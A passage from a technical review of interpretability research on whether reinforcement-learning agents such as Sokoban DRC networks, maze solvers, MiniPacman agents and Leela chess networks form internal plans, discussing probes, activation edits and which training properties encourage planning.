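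### Does the maze agent compute a route?

The agent's choices suggest that it takes some account of the path. In about 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the square where the paths separate, and the number of steps from the cheese to that square.

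They repeated this analysis for 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. In all of them, the agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer. The straight-line distance from the point of choice had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one. In an illustrated pair of mazes with equal straight-line distances, the agent was also far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. An agent that considered only straight-line distance would not distinguish between the two mazes.

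Still, path length had little weight in the main analysis. Without it, prediction accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 81.9%, partly because the two distances from the point of choice are strongly correlated.

Even a network that measures path length exactly doesn't need a plan. It could spread a signal from the cheese through the open squares, weakening with every step, and then always move towards the stronger signal. The activations would hold a map of distances, but no sequence of future moves.

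A probe for the squares an agent will cross could distinguish a plan from a map of distances to the cheese. If two squares are each six steps from the cheese but only one is on the agent's path, a map of distances gives both the same value, while a plan marks only the one on the path. Mini and colleagues report no such probe, and they did not trace how the later layers combine the goal with the walls to choose a step. Their results therefore give no evidence either way about whether this network plans.

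### Networks that draw the whole route

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) tests networks that receive a picture of a maze and return a picture of the path. These networks are not agents, and they learned from correct solutions instead of reward. They were trained to output a path, so it is unsurprising that they can find one. The paper investigates whether they learned a general procedure for doing so.

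The two main networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, come from earlier work and have 780,000 weights each. They apply the same block of layers *T* repeatedly to the maze *d*, then convert the result into a picture with a final block *P*:

$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d), \qquad \text{output} = P(u_K)$$

Increasing *K* thus allows more computation for larger mazes. Both networks trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares, each with a dead end as its start and only one path to the target.

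With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes of each size up to 99 by 99, which has 121 times the area of a training maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell beyond 59 by 59.

Letting the start have several open neighbours was a much smaller change, but it caused more trouble. Accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net, and more repetitions didn't help. Accuracy also fell sharply when Knutson and colleagues removed walls to create loops.

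The failures on loops point to dead-end filling, a procedure that repeatedly fills in any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. In any maze without loops, this leaves only the path. But if the start and the target lie on opposite sides of a ring of open squares, every square in the ring has two open neighbours, so the procedure fills none of them and returns the whole ring.

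DT-Net makes the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers. This agrees with the account of a similar maze network in the discussion of search in Sokoban. The match is also good evidence that DT-Net doesn't choose between routes by comparing their lengths, since it would then return one side of the ring. However, DT-Net, unlike dead-end filling, is sensitive to how many neighbours the start has, so the match holds only for mazes that start at a dead end, as in training.

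Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes, some with loops. Even when the generator opened each wall with a probability of 1%, overall accuracy rose sharply, especially for DT-Net. But as loops became more common in training, the networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' output to any known procedure. Training with loops may have replaced a simple method that scales well with one that handles more kinds of maze but scales badly.

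They also recorded DT-Net's activations over more than 3,000 repetitions. In all 100 mazes of 39 by 39 squares, the activations ended up alternating between two states, even though the network solves such mazes perfectly. Activations that keep changing are therefore not a sign that a network is still improving its route. Researchers have to measure the route itself to show that, as Bush and colleagues did during thinking steps in Sokoban.

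### Shorter plans in MiniPacman

In an appendix to their Sokoban paper, Bush and colleagues applied their probes to MiniPacman, a simplified version of the arcade game. The agent walks through a maze, eats food and avoids ghosts, which chase it along paths computed by A*. After it eats one of four power pills, the ghosts flee for 20 turns and it can eat them. Food earns 1 point, a pill 2 and a ghost 5. When all the food is gone, the maze refills with food and usually more ghosts.

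Running into a ghost in MiniPacman can end the episode, but most other mistakes do little harm. An agent that takes the wrong corridor can turn round, and food it has missed stays where it is, whereas a bad push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable.

They trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on randomly generated 13 by 13 mazes, using the same method as for Sokoban. They first probed the network for the concept that had worked in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, and found little evidence that the network represents it.

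This may be because the question is harder to answer in MiniPacman than in Sokoban. In Sokoban, the agent never returns to many of the squares, and its route to the end of the level is short and fairly predictable. In MiniPacman, every open square starts with food and gets more when the maze refills, so the agent will return to nearly all of them, perhaps hundreds of steps later and by a route that depends on where the ghosts are. A network could plan its next 20 steps perfectly and still not represent the answer for most of the board.

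Bush and colleagues then limited the predictions to the agent's next 16 steps, and the probes could make them from the activations. Probes that read a single square predicted well whether the agent would visit it, but probes that also had to predict the direction did much better when they could read a 3 by 3 block. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network stores directions across neighbouring squares or stores only which squares the agent will visit.

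The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat. The paths grew step by step, as in Sokoban, but the agent changed large parts of them more often and seemed to consider several at once. Path length also varied with the distance to the target. This may explain the fairly low probe scores, since a fixed limit of 16 steps cuts some plans short and extends past the end of others.

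Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They report no edits to the activations in MiniPacman, so the results suggest that a short-term plan can be read from the activations, but not that it drives the agent's moves. Sixteen steps is also a short horizon in a maze, where a corridor may leave few choices. The agent had the same design as the Sokoban agent, and that design suits grids, so the result extends the finding to another game but not to another kind of network.

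### What a failed search is worth

The first MiniPacman probe failed on a network in which a better question then found something. A negative result of this kind is informative only if the search would probably have found a plan had there been one. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the network has a plan, and *s* the chance that the search would find it. If the search never finds a plan where there is none, the probability after a failure is

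$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

If the probability that an agent plans starts at 50%, a failed search that would find one plan in five lowers it to 44%, and one that would find nine in ten lowers it to 9%. Nobody has searched for plans in the CoinRun and corner maze agents, so *s* is zero and the probability doesn't change.

Researchers can roughly estimate *s* by trying a method on a network known to hold a plan. Du and Chung had AI systems study a Sokoban agent, and the results show how easily a search can miss a plan. One language model began by studying how the agent keeps track of fixed walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning. After a prompt to reconsider its direction, it applied the same analysis to the boxes. When Du and Chung removed these prompts, along with a supervisor that kept the models from changing topic too soon, the share of known findings that the models recovered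 fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with the largest losses among findings about interventions.

In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer from failed decoding that agents trained without the extra position task don't encode their position. The agents' weaker performance in large worlds supports this, but there is room for doubt here too, because they might store some information about places in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

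To show that a network doesn't plan, researchers would need a search for planning with a known success rate and an alternative explanation that predicts what the network does. Dead-end filling is the best such explanation here, because it predicts DT-Net's mistakes as well as its successes. For the maze agent of Mini and colleagues, the alternative could be that the agent uses the map of distances. Researchers would have to find that map in the activations, show that changing a value on it redirects the agent, and show that they can't find future squares in this network with probes that work on a network known to plan.

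## Which properties of the training levels mattered?

Sokoban has several features that could each encourage planning. Its levels have an enormous number of possible layouts, solutions are long, and a bad push can be impossible to undo. Agents also see the whole board, and each push changes only neighbouring squares. The agents trained with all of these features at once, so we can't tell from their internal plans which features mattered.

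To find out which properties of the levels mattered, researchers would have to change one, train new networks and look for plans in each network. No published study appears to have done this for Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues leave the role of the environment's dynamics to future work. The available evidence comes from comparisons between games, mathematical arguments, and experiments that measured only behaviour.

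### Many layouts under the same rules

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a general method is more worthwhile when there are more different situations. The most direct test in Sokoban comes from Guez and colleagues, who trained agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels, all from the unfiltered training set. They compared DRC(3,3) with the smaller DRC(1,1) and tested every agent on the same unseen levels.

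The main measure was the generalisation gap, the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). Most of what the larger network learned therefore also worked on new levels, while the smaller network depended much more on the levels it had seen.

With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on, which is surprising because a network can usually fit a small set of examples more easily than a large one. Guez and colleagues believe the agents had trouble exploring. An agent learns from a level only if it sometimes succeeds there, and a large set offers a gradual path from easy levels to hard ones. A random sample of 1,000 levels should contain about the same proportion of easy levels as the full set, but it has fewer levels that are slightly harder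 than those the agent can already solve.

They also trained both networks to imitate an expert player, which removes the need to explore. On small sets of levels, the two networks had similar training errors, but DRC(3,3) again generalised better. The reinforcement learning experiment gave very similar results in Boxworld, a game in which the agent opens coloured boxes with single-use keys. The three Boxworld training sets had about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels.

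These experiments measured how many levels the agents solved, not what their networks represented. The DRC(3,3) trained on 10,000 levels might represent the same box routes as one trained on 900,000, or it might use a good collection of heuristics. The agents trained on 1,000 levels are even harder to interpret, because if they had no plans, the reason could be too little variety in the levels or that they never learned to play well.

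A count of possible positions shows why agents can't memorise whole boards. On an empty 8 by 8 board, the number of ways to place four boxes, four targets and an agent on separate squares is

$$\binom{64}{4} \times \binom{60}{4} \times 56 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

Even if an agent never saw the same position twice, it would see only about one in 17,000 of these positions in a billion training steps. Different wall arrangements make the total far larger.

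An agent can do well without either planning or memorising boards. Whether a square is a corner depends only on which of its four neighbours are walls, so there are 16 cases to learn, and a small number of levels would contain all the ones that matter. A heuristic about corners then works on all 17 trillion positions. Varying the layout makes such heuristics fail only if the right move often depends on how distant parts of the board fit together. In CoinRun, an extreme case, the agent could succeed across 100,000 layouts by moving right and avoiding obstacles.

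*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) comes closer to separating kinds of variety. It keeps the world fixed and varies the agent's first set of tasks along one axis at a time, before training it on a second set. More variety along any axis improved performance on the second set. But after training on the second set, agents did better on the first set only if that set had included more topologies, each of which requires the agent to make progress in a different order.

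This result suggests that variety has a different effect when it changes what the agent must do. The study also found that agents trained on more varied levels started the second set with more accurate estimates of future reward. But an agent can make better estimates without planning, and these measurements don't show whether the agents represented future actions.

Researchers could run a similar comparison in Sokoban by training the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, then using probes and edits to look for box routes in each version. All versions would need to reach about the same success rate in training, perhaps by starting with very easy levels. They should also compare the versions on test levels that all of them solve, because erratic play makes any plan harder to decode.

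### Mistakes that can't be undone

An agent gains more from checking a push in advance if a single push can make the level unsolvable. But delay counts against the agent, so waiting is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of solving the level enough to make up for the lost time.

Suppose each step costs 0.1 points, finishing earns 10, and an episode ends after 120 steps. If the agent needs 30 steps, it scores 10 − 3 = 7. With six thinking steps beforehand, it scores 6.4. If it ruins the level and runs out of time, it scores −12. Let *p* be its chance of success without the pause and *q* its chance with it. Leaving out the smaller rewards for individual boxes, the pause pays if

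$$6.4q - 12(1-q) > 7p - 12(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad q > 1.033\,p$$

Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 76.6% of medium levels, so the pause would have to raise this by at least 2.5 percentage points, to 79.1%. The measured gain of 4.7 points exceeds that.

However, training also discounted future reward by 3% per step, so the condition becomes approximately

$$q > \frac{p}{0.97^6} \approx 1.20\,p$$

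To make up for the pause, the success rate on medium levels would now have to rise from 76.6% to about 92%, far more than it did. A step penalty of 0.01 gives nearly the same result. Pausing before every medium level would therefore have reduced the return that training was meant to increase, unless it also made the solutions substantially shorter.

Pausing every time would have been even less worthwhile on the unfiltered levels used in training. The trained network solves 99.3% of them, so no improvement could make up for six extra steps on every level. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent does it selectively, on levels where it would otherwise probably fail. For example, a pause that raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% is easily worth the delay. The agent's pacing fits this account, since it occurs in only some levels.

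If the agent could undo its mistakes, pausing would be much less valuable. Suppose it could pull boxes, and repairing a bad push took four extra steps. The mistake would lower the score by 0.4 points and the pause by 0.6, so pausing would lose points even if it always prevented the mistake.

The calculation applies only to waiting. The penalty and the discount depend on how many moves the agent makes, not on how much its network computes before each one. DRC(3,3) gets three internal passes per move without losing reward, and it can keep computing during useful moves. A plan that needs no extra moves can therefore be useful even when mistakes are easy to repair. The short paths that Bush and colleagues found in MiniPacman may be an example.

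### Why reward can favour waiting

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) analyses when training by reward alone leads an agent to spend time thinking. In the paper's model, an agent has a thought state as well as a state in the world. It can take an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes only the thought state and earns no reward. A pacing loop in Sokoban is similar because it changes the network's memory but leaves the board unchanged, although it incurs the step penalty.

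They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If it took *k* of them before acting, the discount γ would reduce its return by a factor of γᵏ. The agent could do better by taking the same ordinary action immediately. Thinking is therefore useful only while the policy is imperfect. An improvement step in training selects a thought action at state *s* only if

$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > q(s, \tau, a) \quad \text{for every ordinary action } a$$

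Here *τ* is the current thought state, *τ'* is the thought state that the thought action leads to, *v* is the expected return from *τ'*, and *q* is the expected return from taking action *a* now. The agent must therefore already act better in *τ'* than in *τ*, by enough to make up for the delay.

In the main example, an agent has to walk right along a row of ten squares to reach a goal. It starts with a bad policy in one thought state and a good policy in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches to the good thought state before walking. After four rounds, it switches only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it no longer switches at all. Similarly, the benefit of a forced pause faded on medium Sokoban levels as the network got better at them.

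The proof assumes that the policy can become perfect in every state. A network with 1.29 million weights that faces trillions of positions can't store the right move for each, so it may always benefit from more computation. If so, layout variety would keep the network's immediate choices imperfect, and the irreversibility of mistakes would make the resulting errors serious enough to justify waiting. Neither Hanna and Corrado nor the Sokoban researchers tested this extension of the theory.

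An undo button would be a good way to test the effect of irreversibility by itself. Pressing it would reverse the last push and use up one step in some training runs, ten in others and thirty in others. The layouts and the shortest solutions would stay the same, because a perfect player never needs to undo a push. If irreversibility encourages planning, networks trained with undo buttons that use fewer steps should have weaker or shorter routes in their activations, or the routes should appear later in training.

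### Long solutions and difficult levels

In a long level, an agent has more chances to make a fatal mistake. If it has a 99% chance of making each decision correctly, it gets 30 decisions all right 74% of the time, but 60 decisions all right only 55% of the time. Small weaknesses in a heuristic therefore matter more as solutions get longer, if mistakes can't be undone and at least some decisions are difficult.

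Training on harder levels produces stronger agents. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of medium test levels after a billion steps of training on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' network, trained for the same number of steps on unfiltered levels, solved 70.4% of medium levels. The two groups used different code, so the training levels may not explain the whole difference. It is also unclear from these figures whether harder training leads to more planning or just to better heuristics for hard positions.

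Explicit search can still achieve considerably better results on the hardest levels. A larger DRC trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard set in less than 48 minutes. Guez and colleagues' hand-written tree search, guided by a DRC(1,1), solved 94% but took ten hours.

The Sokoban networks with the best evidence of internal plans were trained on unfiltered levels, which are mostly easy. A small network with no memory between moves solves about 95% of them. The remaining 5% is about 45,000 of the 900,000 training levels, and the networks might have learned to plan mostly because of these.

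Another possibility is that easy levels were enough to make planning useful early in training, since they are difficult for an untrained network. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from extra thinking time had appeared within 70 million training steps. At 100 million steps, the network solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels but only 47.9% of medium ones, so it gained most of this benefit while it was still learning to solve ordinary levels.

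Researchers could test this with two training sets, one containing only the levels that the small network solves without memory and the other only the levels that it fails. If a network trained on the first set, the easy 95%, still developed box routes with the same influence on its moves, rare hard levels would not be necessary.

They would also have to separate solution length from difficulty. A long corridor makes for a long solution with few choices, while a small room crowded with boxes may have a short solution and many traps. The zigzag levels that Taufeeque and colleagues used to test their network could serve as long but simple training levels. The comparison between thinking time and A* suggests that length may matter more than the number of alternatives, as we would expect of a network that extends its routes square by square.

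### Language models trained in four environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which properties of a training environment help language-model agents in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model by reinforcement learning in one of four text environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks; SciWorld, a simulated laboratory; and a text version of Sokoban with a single box.

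For each environment, the researchers ranked the models trained in the other three. They then added up each model's ranks, so lower totals are better. The table shows the results for models that had first learned from examples of play.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average episode length | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
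| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents generalise better after training in environments with more information in each observation and greater "planning complexity". They measure planning complexity by average episode length, which may largely reflect how often the agent fails, because they capped episodes at 50 steps and counted every failure as 50. The average for Sokoban was 44.0 steps, and the starting model solved only 14.1% of Sokoban levels in their evaluation. If it succeeded equally often when they measured episode length, the solved levels took about seven steps on average, and failures account for nearly all of the 44.0.

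Better generalisation here mostly meant that the model lost less of its existing ability in other environments. Training in Sokoban reduced its success rate from 38.3% to 34.0% in WebShop and from 18.0% to 13.0% in SciWorld. Training in ALFWorld instead reduced these rates more, to 30.5% and 10.0%.

The experimenters directly changed only one of the two properties, the amount of text in the observations. They added irrelevant details, such as a wall's colour, without changing the task. In the experiments with the same starting model as in the table, this raised the combined success rate in the other environments by 5.7% to 33.4% relative to its previous value. So the amount of text seems to affect generalisation, but the evidence for planning complexity is a correlation across four environments. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

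All of these measurements concern behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether any model represented future actions. Language models also already have a great deal of knowledge from earlier training. The study gives some reason to include difficult tasks in training, but little evidence that difficulty produces internal plans.

### Local rules and a visible board

In Sokoban, what a square contains after a move depends only on nearby squares, and the same rules apply everywhere on the board. A network can therefore learn what a push does in one place and reuse it elsewhere. For this reason, Bush and colleagues expected a plan to consist of separate facts about individual squares, and they chose their probes accordingly. Taufeeque and colleagues later found extension kernels that do work this way.

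Look-ahead doesn't depend on rules that are local in this sense, since Leela looks ahead in chess, where a rook can cross the whole board in one move. But Leela's input supplies the geometry of these moves, so its look-ahead may still depend on a short list of reusable rules.

A visible board also lets the network start working on a complete solution before the first move. In ForageWorld, the agent sees only about 1% of the world at a time, so it has to find food and water before it can plan a route to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also made the cows wander and the patches run out of food, so a detailed plan for the next 50 steps would often become outdated. The agent might do better to choose a general direction and decide the details later.

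The strongest evidence for plans and look-ahead comes from games in which the agent sees the whole board, but these games are also the easiest to study. When part of the world is hidden, researchers have more difficulty deciding which future event to probe for, because a sensible agent may not have chosen one yet. The weak evidence from ForageWorld could therefore reflect less planning, plans of another kind, or an unsuitable probe.

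Researchers could separate these explanations by training agents on ordinary Sokoban levels but showing them only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around the player. The layouts, rules and solutions would stay the same, and the existing probes would still apply. If the agent plans, the probes should be able to detect a route between a box and a target once the agent has seen both, even if one is out of view again.

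Testing the effect of local rules requires a different change. Researchers could make a pushed box slide until it hits an obstacle, so that the result of a push depends on distant squares. This would also change which levels are solvable and how long their solutions are, so the researchers would have to select levels that match the originals in solvability and solution length.

### Changing goals

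An agent with one fixed goal can learn what to do in each situation without learning much about what its other actions would cause. If the goal changes, the agent needs to act differently in the same situation, but the rules of the world stay the same, so knowing them helps with every goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this idea. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. They consider any agent whose chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, for all goals up to depth *n*. From its choices alone, one can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

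$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose pressing "up" on a slippery square works 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with up to 26 subgoals, the estimate is within 12 percentage points of the true value. With up to 101 subgoals, it is within 6 percentage points.

In the proof, this information is recovered from the agent's choice between two bets. In the slippery example, the agent presses "left" to bet that at most *k* of its next 100 tries at "up" will succeed, or "right" to bet that more than *k* will. If *k* is 60, the second bet is much better, so a competent agent presses "right". If *k* is 90, it presses "left". An experimenter who finds the value of *k* at which the agent switches learns that "up" works about 80% of the time.

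Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, yet its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They tested a simplified version of their method for recovering these probabilities from an agent's choices in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The average error was low, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

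The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban agents. It assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, because the agent has to return to the same square to repeat the bet, but some pushes in Sokoban can't be undone. The Sokoban agents also never receive different goals as instructions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. Its proof requires competence at fewer goals, but the agent must still be able to reach every state from every other.

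Even where the theorem applies, recovering a world model from an agent does not show that the agent searches. An agent could consist of a table listing the best action for every state and goal. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, but the agent would only look up actions, without computing future moves. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A network of limited size is unlikely to store such a table when there are many goals, but that argument rests on the network's size, not on the theorem.

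Sokoban also shows that agents can learn to plan without instructions that change the goal. However, the targets are in different places in each level, so the network has to work out new destinations every time. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level. The goals in XLand varied widely, but we can't tell what this contributed to planning without looking for planned actions inside those agents.

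Researchers could vary the goals in Sokoban without changing the layouts by colouring the boxes and targets. One group of agents would always have to put each box on the target of the same colour. Another group would train on the same levels but receive an instruction at the start of each episode assigning each colour of box to a target. Researchers would have to choose assignments with solutions of similar length, so that neither group faces harder puzzles. They could then compare the groups on how well the planned routes can be read from the network and how strongly those routes influence the agents' moves. They could also test whether changing the instruction halfway through a level makes the network change its planned routes before it moves another box.

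## How much came from the network and the training signal?

Training one network on different levels would isolate the effect of the levels. Most of the available comparisons do the reverse and train different networks on the same levels. Guez and colleagues trained seven designs on the unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on unseen ones:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
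|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

A ResNet is a deep feedforward network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The flat LSTM is a recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers that isn't arranged in the shape of the board. The imagination-augmented agent, ATreeC and the value iteration network all have parts designed for planning, but they did worse than the plain convolutional network.

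All seven agents played the same levels, so the levels alone can't explain why one solves 99% and another 56%. If the network matters this much for playing well, it may also matter for whether planning develops, although a high success rate isn't evidence of planning.

The value iteration network illustrates how much depends on the fit between network and game. It repeats a calculation of roughly this form:

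$$Q_a = R + \gamma\,(W_a * V), \qquad V = \max_a Q_a$$

Here *R* is a map of rewards, *V* a map with one value per square, and *W*ₐ a learned filter that encodes where action *a* leads. With each repetition, value spreads one step further from the goal. This suits games where the agent walks around obstacles. In one such game, on a 32 by 32 grid, the value iteration network solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a plain convolutional network. After ten million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% and the value iteration network 97%. In Sokoban, the value of standing on a square depends on where all the boxes are, which a single map of squares can't easily express. The value iteration network was also tiny, with about 63,000 weights in Sokoban.

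### Why a grid-shaped memory helps

A DRC updates every square with the same filters, so what it learns about a push to the right in one corner applies to the whole board. The flat LSTM first compresses the encoded picture from 3,200 numbers to 200, and its memory has no fixed place for each square. In the worst case, it would have to learn the effect of a push separately for each of 64 squares and four directions, which is 256 cases compared with the DRC's four.

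But the DRC and the LSTM also differ in memory size. Each DRC layer stores 3,200 numbers and each LSTM layer only 200, which may be part of why the LSTM did worse. A flat memory of 3,200 numbers, with an input of the same size, would need about 80 million weights per layer, which is a good reason to use the grid.

Some other parts of the DRC mattered less. When Guez and colleagues removed the shortcut that summarises the whole board, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. A simpler grid-shaped memory with half the weights performed almost as well as the original.

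The flat network that gained nothing from thinking steps was a smaller one, LSTM(1,1), with one layer and one pass per move. Its result suggests that carrying memory from move to move isn't enough for a network to benefit from thinking steps. It's weaker evidence about flat memories in general, because a small network that plays badly may have no useful computation to continue during those steps.

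Outside puzzle games, the grid-shaped memory helped less consistently. DRC(3,3) scored much higher than the flat LSTMs on two of five Atari games and about the same on the other three. In these tests, the LSTMs received the encoded picture without compression.

### Routes in other Sokoban networks

Researchers have looked for box routes in several Sokoban networks besides DRC(3,3). Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. report these results in appendices, in less detail than their main experiments.

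| Network | Studied by | Training steps | Box routes readable? | Did edits steer the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | Yes, mainly over short distances | Not reported |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | Yes | Yes, less reliably for boxes |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | Yes, in layers 6 to 8 | Yes, for boxes better in layer 6 than in layer 8 |
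| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | 250 million | Yes, best around layer 10 | Yes, with high success in the first layer |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | Yes | Not reported |

DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) both perform nine layer updates per move, like DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each. After 100 million steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more of the medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more, which could be chance. Plans therefore don't require repeated passes before each move, and several different layers seem more useful than repeating one.

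DRC(9,1) takes more moves than the other two to settle on a plan. Its box routes also show why readability and influence need separate tests. The probe read them somewhat more accurately in layer 8 than in layer 6, but editing them worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network changes its box routes only in layer 6 and that the later layers use them to compute the agent's own steps.

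DRC(1,1) gets one layer update per move, and its plans are poorer than those of DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 score for its box probe of 72.3% in one place and 60% in another, compared with 84% to 86% for DRC(3,3). Its plans still improve during thinking steps. It also paces, and about 60% of its early cycles disappear when it gets time to think, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). Some of this weakness may come from a poor training run, since the group matched the original learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet but not for DRC(1,1).

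### Two accounts of the ResNet

The ResNets are the most informative of these networks because they have no memory and must work out any plan in a single pass.

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. agree that box routes can be read from a ResNet and that they become clearer over the first part of the network. In the 24-block network, the single-square probe for boxes improved until about layer 10 and the one for the agent's path until about layer 16, after which both got worse. In the nine-block network, the best single-layer score was 63.9%, from a layer in the first half. A probe that read all layers together reached 84.5%, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the routes. That probe read 1,024 numbers per square, compared with 192 for the DRC(3,3) probe, so its high score doesn't mean that the ResNet's plans are as good as the DRC(3,3)'s.

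The two papers differ in how far they tested the routes. Bush and colleagues edited the activations and could steer the agent in both types of handmade level. Taufeeque and colleagues call their ResNet's plan causal in their introduction, but in the ResNet experiments they describe, they only read the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues also emphasise that the plan doesn't improve from one move to the next, because the network starts again each time. Bush and colleagues emphasise that it improves from layer to layer, much as a DRC's plan improves from pass to pass. These findings are compatible because the first is about changes between moves and the second is about changes between layers within a single pass.

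The steering results don't clearly show that the edits changed the network's plan. Edits worked very well in the first layer, although probes were more accurate in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts its plan in the first layer and refines it afterwards. But the first layer can do little to compute a route, and its activations mostly represent what is on nearby squares. An edit meant to represent "never push a box here" might therefore work by making the square look like a wall. The usual control, which uses random directions, doesn't rule this out because random directions wouldn't have that effect. Probing the edited activations for the contents of the square would help to distinguish the two explanations.

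The training results of Taufeeque and colleagues help show how much memory adds, because they allow a comparison of DRC(3,3) and the ResNet at equal skill. The DRC solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps, and the ResNet needed a billion to reach the same figure. At those points, the DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels and the ResNet 50.0%, so the DRC had no advantage on harder levels. Both later reached 97.9% on unfiltered levels, the DRC after 500 million steps and the ResNet after two billion, but the DRC now solved more medium levels, 66.6% to 59.4%. The DRC's clearest advantage is that it learns faster, though memory may not be the whole reason, because the two networks also differ in other ways.

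The appendices weaken the claim that plans in Sokoban depend on the special design of DRC(3,3). The type of network may still matter, because every network in which researchers have found box routes is convolutional and keeps the shape of the board. The flat LSTM would be the most useful network to examine next. A single-square probe wouldn't work on it, so researchers would have to probe its whole memory and compare the result with an equally large probe on the raw board. If a flat network that plays well also had routes that steer its moves, Sokoban would look like the main cause of the routes, whereas if it played equally well without them, the main cause would look like the board-shaped layout of the convolutional networks.

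### What the training signal already contained

The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, without a teacher or examples of good play. But their networks also had to estimate future reward, with the same recurrent or convolutional layers that chose their moves. In Sokoban, future reward depends largely on how many steps remain, so a network that represents its route can estimate that reward well. Learning to make this estimate may therefore be part of why the networks came to represent routes.

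The steering experiments show that the routes also affect the agent's moves, so they don't serve only the estimate. To find out whether learning the estimate helped create the routes, researchers could train a DRC in which errors in the estimate adjust only the final layer that produces it, and then look for routes as before.

Guez and colleagues trained some DRCs to imitate an expert. Probing an imitation-trained DRC(3,3) and a reward-trained one on the same levels would separate the effect of the training signal from that of the game. If probes found similar routes in both, reward would not be essential for forming them.

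In other cases the training signal contains more information about the future. AdA's training included predicting its next few actions. Leela's training target came from a search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed version of that search. Lin and colleagues call Leela's training reinforcement learning, which describes the whole cycle of self-play, while Miłosz and colleagues call it supervised distillation, which describes only how the network learns from the recorded games.

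### Training a chess network without search

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further by self-play without any search. They started from BT4, the network that missed the mate in one. At each position, the network picked a move in a single pass, and training compared its expected score before and after the move:

$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

Here *v* is the expected score of the player to move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position is worth 0.5 and a move leaves the opponent with a position worth 0.3, the player's expected score rises to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The move's *A* is +0.2, so training makes the move more probable.

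A penalty kept the network close to its old self:

$$\beta \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}$$

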